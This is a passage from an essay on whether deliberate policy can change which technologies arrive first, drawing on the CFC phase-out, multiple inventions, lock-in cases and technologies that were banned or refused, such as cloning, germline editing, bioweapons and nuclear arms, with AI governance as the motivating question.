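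According to Dugoua, manufacturers began looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and thought regulation that would force customers to pay was unlikely. The Protocol required a 50% cut by 1998, restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to ban imports of products made with them. A company could therefore expect CFCs to become steadily more costly to use, and its competitors faced the same rules.

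To measure the effect on invention, Dugoua identified 14 molecules that experts had considered promising substitutes and counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them. She compared them with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Patents mentioning the substitutes were few and flat before 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. When she instead weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history, the increases were 135% and 180%. Dugoua published the final version of the study in 2025.

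The gap between 400% and 135% shows how much the result depends on the comparison. Timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because alarm was growing in the same years. Scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 and established in March 1988 that CFCs were the cause. To check whether consumer pressure could explain the result, Dugoua looked at molecules that do not appear in consumer products and found a similar increase. Companies may still have expected national bans even without a treaty. But manufacturers knew about the suspected danger in 1981 and still abandoned the research, so concern without regulation had not been enough to sustain it.

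Another explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that substitutes for CFCs already existed. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, had identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. By 1988 the company was talking about a large new market. Dugoua agrees that chemists had known many of these molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to redesign equipment to use them. Patents climbed gradually over several years, whereas they should have jumped once in 1987 if companies had merely hidden finished inventions until the treaty.

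Both accounts are partly true. Researchers could respond quickly because DuPont and others already had candidates, but DuPont and the others had left them undeveloped for most of a decade because nobody would pay for them.

Game theorists had a more general reason to doubt that the treaty changed much. In standard models, countries sign an environmental agreement only if it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Dugoua replies that a modest agreement can make a stronger one affordable. For example, if a full ban is worth 10 to each country but costs 15, no country will sign it. The first half of the cut is worth 5 and costs only 3, because companies can recycle and waste less. The second half is also worth 5 but would cost 12 today. If the first agreement leads companies to invent substitutes that cut that cost to 4, countries will sign the second as well. Something like this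 happened in 1990 and 1992, when governments tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out.

Individual decisions mattered too. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled members of his administration to approve the treaty. At about the same time, Britain, the strongest European opponent, gave up its turn in the presidency of the European Community and with it the lead in the negotiations. In 1986, no one could have predicted the agreement from market forces.

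### Choice acting through payoffs

Very few of the inventors in these cases had to care about the purpose of the policy. More than 96% of the patents on CFC substitutes went to for-profit organizations. By one early estimate, limiting CFC production to its 1980 level would have raised CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. Dugoua used that estimate to convert her lower figure into an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27, within the range Popp found for energy prices. By this measure, companies responded to a global political decision about as strongly as they respond to higher energy prices.

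Deliberate choice can therefore work through payoffs, so a larger role for one does not mean a smaller role for the other. Fuel taxes, patent terms, trial rules, insurance coverage and trade sanctions all determine what an inventor can earn. The studies support the first part of the claim, that research follows payoffs. But they are evidence against the idea that only funders, competitors and buyers decide its direction, because legislators and regulators had set many of the payoffs.

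The history of CFCs counts against the strong version of the claim, that decisions cannot change the order. CFCs had large and immediate payoffs, judged by what manufacturers believed at the time, but a global decision let more expensive substitutes overtake them. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Barnett and colleagues could reply that their rule covers only technologies with "overwhelming" advantages, and that a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. That distinction is fair, but it limits the strong version to technologies that have no close substitute.

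The moderate version is compatible with this evidence, including one successful treaty, because it allows laws to shift the path and says only that global choice rarely does. None of these studies fully tests the claim about order, because they measure how many patents or trials a field produces, and a field can produce many patents and still succeed later than another.

### Competition between states

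Governments also have payoffs, and Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry between countries makes them adopt new technology faster. They used more than 90,000 observations of how fast about 160 countries adopted 20 important technologies, such as railroads, telephones and tractors, over almost two centuries. Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. Governments' policies to promote new technology were also related to their worries about foreign competition.

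The sample is smaller than it looks because all countries share the same international system in any given year, and that system has changed only a limited number of times since 1820. Those changes often came during wars and depressions, which makes the effect of rivalry hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time.

Milner and Solstad also study adoption rather than invention, and they try to explain why many technologies spread quickly in the same period, not why some spread before others. Their results therefore don't show whether rivalry favors AI over human enhancement.

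Their review of earlier work cites Comin and Hobijn, who found that when a new technology competes with an older one, lobbying by established interests may account for up to half of the observed variation in adoption. An industry that stands to lose from a new technology can therefore hold it back in its own country, even if nobody decided that the country should do without it.

### When a few firms develop the technology

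Most of these estimates are averages over many companies. An elasticity of 0.35 describes how inventors respond as a group, though some of them will always be stubborn, mistaken or short of cash. In AI, only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems, so their individual decisions don't average out. One founder's beliefs or one investor's patience could redirect the whole field in a way that studies of patents would not have predicted.

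The usual measures of invention also work less well for AI. Drug companies have to patent early and register their trials, which is why economists know so much about them. AI developers can keep a training method secret and still sell access to the model, so a count of AI patents would miss much of the important work. And the researchers studied moderate changes in price or market size. If one technology already earns hundreds of times as much as another, an elasticity from the car industry is little help in estimating what it would take to reverse their positions.

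Concentration could make deliberate choice easier, because a government has fewer companies to watch and each company can see whether its rivals comply. The CFC industry was also fairly concentrated. But large companies can also resist regulation. American industry blocked the Environmental Protection Agency's 1980 attempt to limit CFCs, and their remaining uses went unregulated until the treaty.

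The most important difference from the CFC case may be how well the substitute meets customers' needs. Under the Montreal Protocol, customers replaced one chemical with another that did the same work. A similar agreement on AI would be easiest if safer designs could do most of what customers want, so that companies competed to improve those designs. If customers mainly want a machine that can replace a worker entirely, a tool that still needs the worker is a much poorer substitute than the replacement chemical was, and there would be more to gain from breaking the agreement.

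## Historical evidence on simultaneous discovery and lock-in

Patent counts show where inventors put their effort, but not what would have happened if different people had been working. To study that, historians can look at inventors who solved the same problem independently, and at societies that developed without contact with each other. These cases provide evidence about whether a capability appears at all, when it appears, and which design people end up using.

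### Inventions with several inventors

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable*, they concluded that an invention does not depend on any one inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know of it in advance.

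Another sociologist, Robert Merton, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Both payoffs and policy can affect the number of investigators, because a large market or a government contract can draw people to a problem. Merton also noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

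In 1961 he had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", his word for discoveries made more than once. On this view, only discoveries made just once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

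Barnett and colleagues argue that the course of technology is already fixed, relying on Merton and three well-known cases. The best of these is aluminum. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that they could make the metal by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. The match in both date and method suggests that even the design may not be open to choice where chemistry allows few solutions. But both men knew the chemistry of their day, and generators had recently made large electric currents affordable. As *Measure for Measure* notes, researchers can work independently of each other and still depend on the knowledge of their time. A multiple discovery therefore does not rule out unexplored branches of science.

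Barnett and colleagues report that Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. *How Common Is Multiple Invention* (Potter, 2025) puts the first runs in 1938 and 1939, but the gap is short either way. This is good evidence that two countries that both wanted faster military aircraft developed jet engines at about the same time.

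The telephone is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery because one inventor may have taken the idea from the other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on February 14, 1876. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* reports that, according to one of Bell's biographers, Gray had the idea only after hearing rumors about Bell's plans. But the journalist Seth Shulman has argued that Bell copied from Gray.

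### What a list of multiples omits

A long list of simultaneous discoveries shows that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* collects studies that start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents. Potter instead went through about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important. For each one, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded.

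| What researchers examined | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, from a 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| American patents, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% |
| Important inventions, counting only successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Important inventions, counting descriptions and failed attempts too | 55% |

The patent figure is so low partly because it includes only cases in which the patent office formally decided who was first. The importance of the work probably explains much of the remaining difference. In structural biology, researchers can estimate in advance which proteins will interest their colleagues, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

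Clancy shows how the yearly chance that someone else will publish an abandoned idea compounds over time. If the chance is 2% to 3% every year, the probability that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years is 54% to 67%. If it is 10%, which may be closer to the truth for obviously important ideas, the probability is 12%.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley claims that almost all significant technologies had several near-simultaneous inventors, which is more than Potter's count supports. Lemley also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But a patent owner has no reason to sue unless somebody else is using the invention, so an invention that only one person made will rarely reach a court.

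Potter's list, like any list of inventions, contains only things that somebody invented. No such list includes a useful machine that people could have built in 1850 but nobody thought of. The evidence therefore suggests that many of the most important inventions would have appeared without their inventors, but it cannot show that people invent every useful thing they could.

### Societies that developed apart

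The Aztecs and the Spanish are a much better test of independent discovery than Bell and Gray, who shared a country, a patent office and a body of science. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, their societies had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and the concept of zero. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* similarly claims that ancient technologies appeared in a set order on different continents.

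The comparison is good evidence that large settled societies tend to acquire certain broad capabilities, but weaker evidence about particular devices, because Barnett and colleagues picked out the similarities. The Spanish also got zero from India, through the Arab world, rather than inventing it themselves.

In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago replies with cases in which societies did not converge. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but never drove carts on them. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the llamas' backs.

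The history of the wheelbarrow partly supports Drago. Europeans had carts for thousands of years but seem to have made little use of wheelbarrows before the Middle Ages. People can evidently go a long time without building a simple, useful device, even when they have all the parts. But there is no sign that anyone in Mesoamerica considered carts and decided against them. Drago concludes that either civilizations can choose their priorities or people do not always invent the best technology, but only the first would count as steering.

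Drago also notes that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and attributes this to a lack of competition. This fits Dafoe's theory that rivalry between societies forces them to become alike.

Barnett and colleagues compare technology to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. The two eyes provide the same capability, but their designs differ in an important detail. In vertebrates, nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. In octopuses, the fibers run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot.

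### How long an invention can wait

According to Barnett and colleagues, inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Other technologies took far longer. Potter, in an essay quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, writes that the ingredients of the maser, a forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Drago mentions an ancient Greek machine for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched for about fifteen centuries, and Roman concrete, which people could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

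People eventually recovered these abilities or found something better, so the cases do not refute Bostrom's conjecture, which sets no deadline. But a conjecture that can take two thousand years to come true is useless for predicting which of two technologies will come first. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism but argues that the route matters even if the end is fixed. Keller compares this to Britain's colonies, which Keller says were all bound to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in India.

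Wars are close to an experiment on timing. Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations going to enemy work fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. The Cold War kept scientists apart longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then learned that Soviet scientists had done much work on such problems. Yet it is far from clear that the arrival of Soviet mathematics greatly improved American mathematics overall. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides had found them.

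Governments can also make an achievement happen earlier. Drago's example is the 1969 Moon landing, which the United States paid for because it was competing with the Soviet Union, long before anyone could make money from going there. Nobody landed again for more than fifty years after the last Apollo mission in 1972, so with only commercial payoffs to motivate it, the first landing would presumably have come much later.

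These waits affect the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose technology B becomes possible ten years after technology A. A will come first if inventors always need about two years, but B may easily overtake it if thirty years can pass before anyone takes an interest in A. Waits are probably shortest where many well-funded people are looking, as in AI, and longest in neglected fields. It should therefore be easier to speed up a neglected technology than to delay a popular one, because others are ready to replace anyone who leaves a crowded field.

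### The keyboard

The evidence for convergence is strongest on whether a capability appears, weaker on when it appears, and weakest on its design, except where nature allows few solutions, as with aluminum production. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) introduced economists to the typewriter keyboard, now the standard example of an early accident that fixed a design.

The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s. Once people began to type by touch, typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining was costly, so QWERTY's early lead lasted, much as it does in Arthur's model. David believed the industry had settled too soon on the wrong layout, and that the one August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better.

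In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was faster than QWERTY. A Navy study that favored Dvorak's layout had measured the Dvorak typists' speed on their first and last days, but had averaged the QWERTY typists' speed over the first four days and the last four. Because people get faster with practice, averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed, which made its progress look smaller.

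It would also be hard to explain why a much better layout failed. If one were 5% faster, a person who typed for 2,000 hours a year would save about 95 hours a year and recover a hundred hours of retraining in little more than a year. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets and found none that stayed with an inferior product. But laboratory markets have no factories to rebuild, so the study is weak evidence about industries where switching means rebuilding them.

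Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. This is compatible with Liebowitz and Margolis's findings, because QWERTY may have been one of several layouts that were about equally good. In that case, the design was a historical accident that did little harm.

### Designs that governments favored or blocked

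The American government gave one type of nuclear reactor an early push, according to a 1990 article on technological lock-in by the economist Robin Cowan. In the early 1950s, engineers had several promising types. The main candidates cooled the fuel and slowed the neutrons with ordinary ("light") water, heavy water, or gas and graphite. The Navy needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, and it chose light water. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the people with naval experience were in the best position to build one. The first large American station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a design derived from the naval program. Subsidies, and fixed-price contracts on which the manufacturers lost money, later spread light-water reactors in the United States and Europe. Each new plant gave their builders experience that the makers of other types lacked.

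Cowan thought that another type of reactor might have turned out better. Nobody can be sure, because engineers learned much less about the alternatives. The lock-in was incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors. The Navy's decision affected which kind of reactor people used but not whether they would get electricity from nuclear fission, because the Soviet Union and Britain had both connected other types to their grids before Shippingport opened. The Navy was also choosing a reactor for submarines, and nobody had asked which type most of the world's power stations should use for the rest of the century.

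Patent law can also push inventors away from a design. James Watt held a broad patent on his steam engine, and Lemley cites research suggesting that rivals avoided it by reviving high-pressure engines, which people had considered obsolete. In Lemley's account, one of these alternative designs made steam engines practical.

### Machine tools

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as instructions. Both methods automated copying, but record-playback needed a machinist's skill for every new part, while numerical control moved that work to an office.

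Numerical control prevailed over record-playback, and the historian David Noble argued in the 1980s that technical merit did not explain why. The Air Force had paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control and then ordered about a hundred machines for aircraft manufacturers. According to Noble, the Air Force could afford to ignore the cost, the engineers at MIT were attracted to a mathematical solution, and factory managers who had recently faced a wave of strikes wanted to depend less on their machinists. He rejected the assumption that a surviving technology must have been the best, since nobody had given record-playback a comparable chance.

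There are good technical reasons to doubt part of this. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recording can be no more accurate than the original performance. A programmer could change one dimension by altering a few numbers, whereas a machinist might have to cut the whole part again. Private companies were also slow to buy the new machines, which remained a small minority in American factories into the 1970s. Managers desperate to replace skilled workers should have bought them sooner, although the high price may have put them off. Numerical control also did not determine who would have power in the factory. When cheaper computers made it possible to write programs at the machine, many firms, particularly in West Germany, let machinists write them.

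Noble's evidence is therefore better on what managers hoped for than on what caused the result. The Air Force's needs can explain the choice for aircraft parts even if managers had no wish to weaken the unions. Those needs explain less well why companies spent so little on record-playback for simpler jobs, where it might have been cheaper. Recording a skilled worker's movements did survive elsewhere, for example in paint-spraying robots that a painter guided through the job once. Some form of automatic machine tool was clearly coming, and the Air Force, as the biggest customer, had a large part in deciding which form, while the machinists whose work was at stake had almost no say.

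### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart led a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in California that worked on tool augmentation. In 1962 he published a plan for "augmenting human intellect", which he defined as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). He wanted a whole way of working that combined human intuition with better concepts, methods and machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks". His group would use its tools to build better tools. In 1968 the group showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Irby, who was in the audience, recalled being "completely blown away" (*Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*).

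In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange about the lessons of Engelbart's experience, part of their debate over whether a small group with a self-improving technology could overtake the rest of the world.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Engelbart had about as good a head start as anyone could want, because he understood early and in detail what computer tools would look like. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to do better.

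Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have advanced faster than the rest of the world, but he attributed this to the limits of tools, which don't change the user's brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with a typewriter, a word processor he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. A small group also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky expected AI to be different because an AI that improved itself could do more and more of the research that a human team has to get from others.

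Neither man examined why the money stopped. *Douglas Carl Engelbart developing the underlying concepts for contemporary computing* notes that AI was a very popular subject at the same institute. Still, it isn't clear that funders preferred AI to augmentation, since military funding for the institute's best-known AI project, a mobile robot called Shakey, ended in 1972.

The capability spread despite the loss of the laboratory. Yudkowsky remarked that computer mice did take over the world, and a reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that the computing industry as a whole had become the self-improving set of tools that Engelbart wanted. However, TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998) concluded that everyday computing closely resembled the demonstrations of the 1960s but had missed the main point of Engelbart's goals.

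Interim payoffs may explain the difference. A mouse is useful on the first day, and a company can sell it by itself. Engelbart's full system required careful training, and he expected much of its benefit to come from people improving their tools and methods together, which would have been hard to charge for. Companies sold the parts that were easy to learn, and the full system never got a long trial outside his laboratory.

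## Case studies of technologies refused, banned or delayed

Engelbart's full system never got a proper trial because nobody would pay for one, not because people decided against it. Several researchers have looked for technologies that people deliberately rejected even though somebody stood to gain from them. Barnett and colleagues think such restraint is easy where there are "readily available substitutes that work about as well for nearly as cheap", and possible where the benefits come slowly. But they expect it to fail against any technology that quickly brings overwhelming advantages. If they are right, people could hold back biological augmentation much more easily than AI.

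### How researchers collected the cases

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a survey of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Many of the cases still needed investigation. Maas rated each one for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would carry over to AGI, and he called these ratings subjective.

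The technologies in these cases went unused for very different reasons. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, which looks like an oversight rather than a refusal. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns deliberately suppressed firearms for about 250 years.

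One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they weren't worth having. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. He also lists Project West Ford, in which the American military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the same job better. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, but adds that people can also make the opposite mistake. A rejected plan leaves few records, so people later assume that it could never have worked.

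AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to exclude worthless technologies from its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counted a case only if somebody might have expected to capture substantial value and held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to investigate. For each, they recorded the main actors, the period, the value forgone and an explanation.

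AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power might be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and thousands of lives, to the countries that refuse it.
- Trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic, and at least 100,000 lives.

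These are mostly benefits to society, and a company is tempted only by the part it can keep. It isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month or two sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance, and acknowledges that the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

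The two collections also differ on motives. Maas includes Excalibur, a plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which has not investigated the case, lists it among technologies that people failed to pursue for other reasons.

A third collection, in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, including failures, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. By their coding, 29 of these restrained states at least partly, six were short-lived or later collapsed, six failed outright, and three have unknown outcomes. The list leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to limit, so 29 in 44 is not the chance that a given weapon can be controlled. Scharre and Lamberth regard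 arms control as the exception. They consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it, and observe that many successful bans concern weapons of little use.

### Human cloning

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Governments rushed to ban human cloning, and several people promised to do it anyway. They included a physicist, two fertility doctors and the Raëlians, a religious group who said aliens had commanded it (Greely, 2020, *Human reproductive cloning*). The American drug regulator stopped the Raëlians' work at a laboratory in West Virginia. They moved to the Bahamas and announced a cloned baby in 2002, but they never allowed an independent test, and few people believed them.

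Most of these promises came before anyone could have kept them. Scientists first cloned human embryos in 2013, and in 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, with two live births from about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. At that rate, one human baby would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Many countries had no ban, but by 2020 Greely knew of nobody who had tried, or had even announced a plan since the method became workable, which he called a real mystery.

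National laws have done more to restrain human cloning than any global decision. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that the declaration has no legal force and ended a four-year struggle over a treaty. Hardly any government wanted to permit cloned babies, but governments could not agree on a binding ban because they disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research. More than 50 countries had their own bans, according to a United Nations University report described in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*.

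Nobody inspects fertility clinics for clones. A DNA test would expose one, but only if somebody thought to compare the child with the original.

People also gave up very little by not cloning humans. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says no one has really suggested a good reason to clone a person. Greely can think of a few customers, such as grieving parents and egocentric billionaires. The more serious payoff was medical, because cells from an embryo cloned from a patient would match that patient's immune system. But in 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into similar stem cells, without eggs or embryos. This removed most of cloning's interim payoff, so laboratories had little reason to spend years getting better at making cloned human embryos. If they had done that work, scientists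 who wanted only the cells might have made a cloned baby much easier to produce.

### Heritable gene editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, made it far easier to change an embryo's DNA. At a summit in Washington in 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement. Many countries already had laws against it, but elsewhere restraint depended largely on scientists caring what their peers thought of them.

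In November 2018 the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls. A third child from an edited embryo was born some months later. Neither the norm against such editing nor the informal means of enforcing it had stopped him. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected the nature of his work, but none warned the public. By the time a journalist found the project in a register of clinical trials, the twins had been born.

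A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison at the end of 2019. Greely thinks the sentence may have frightened some imitators, or at least taught them to be more careful about where they work. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, had said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos next, but his government called the plan premature and he did not go ahead.

By 2020, more countries prohibited heritable human genome editing than many people realized. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found that year that 75 of 106 countries prohibited it, and noted a treaty that binds 29 European states. The rest had unclear policies or none, and the center's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* adds that no country explicitly permitted it. The center campaigns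 for such bans, but anyone can check its count against its published data.

Parents and clinics have given up little so far by not editing embryos. He Jiankui's stated aim was to protect children from HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing the virus to his child by washing his sperm. For most inherited diseases, a couple can test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Enhancement would be harder to achieve by other means, but nobody yet knows how to do it through editing, and its benefits would take a generation to appear.

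### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed on a treaty against developing, producing or stockpiling them. Military planners had seen some use for these weapons, since American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs could affect very large areas. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and Nixon's advisers feared that a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help poorer countries. The most powerful states therefore had an unusually good reason to want nobody to have biological weapons.

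The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty, helped administer it, and at about the same time began the largest biological weapons program in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people.

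In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades, and outsiders became sure of it only because of the defector's account.

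Inspections might have been hard to arrange even between friendlier governments. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the basic problem that anything a state reveals to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Drug companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Negotiations on an inspection system broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), compliance will probably be even harder to verify for military AI, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

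Scharre and Lamberth classify the treaty as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is fair if the aim was to prevent battlefield use, since no state has openly used biological weapons in battle, but it is generous if the aim was also to stop development, because the main violator was a superpower.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he was relying on a secret Defense Department study that expected up to eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of the eight built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

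The forecasters had reason to expect nuclear weapons to spread. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build them had yet resisted the temptation. Canada was already an exception, since it had taken part in the wartime atomic project and had reactors that produced plutonium, but few other countries had yet faced the choice. The forecasters did not foresee how many governments would decide they were better off without the bomb. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and reports that states abandoned most of them.

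Governments that gave up nuclear weapons chose for themselves, but under heavy pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted few nuclear powers. They protected allies that gave up the bomb and pressured those that hesitated. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first because France, China and several states with active programs stayed out. After India tested a device in 1974, supplier countries restricted exports of nuclear equipment and many more states joined the treaty. Governments could also use sanctions and force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

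Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the materials and sites that states declare, so they can miss what a state hides. They learned in the 1990s that Iraq had run a covert weapons program and that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency then introduced stricter rules, which about 140 states have accepted. Cheating is difficult in any case, because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant.

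A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses the ability to deter an invader by itself. A powerful ally's protection is a partial substitute, but it depends on the ally. In the 1990s, Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for aid and security assurances, some of them from Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

The restraint was also narrow. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers still had about 57,000 of them when the Cold War ended. If a single owner of a technology could ruin the world, limiting it to nine owners would be a failure.

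### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful case because countries with similar knowledge made opposite choices. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them.

| Country | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government, without a parliamentary debate, after the 1973 oil crisis | About 70% of electricity comes from nuclear power |
| United States | Mostly regulators, who kept tightening safety rules | Builders started almost no reactors between 1978 and 2013 that ever ran |
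| Germany | The government, after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan | The last plants closed in April 2023 |
| Italy | Voters, in referendums in 1987 and 2011 | All four plants had closed by 1990 |

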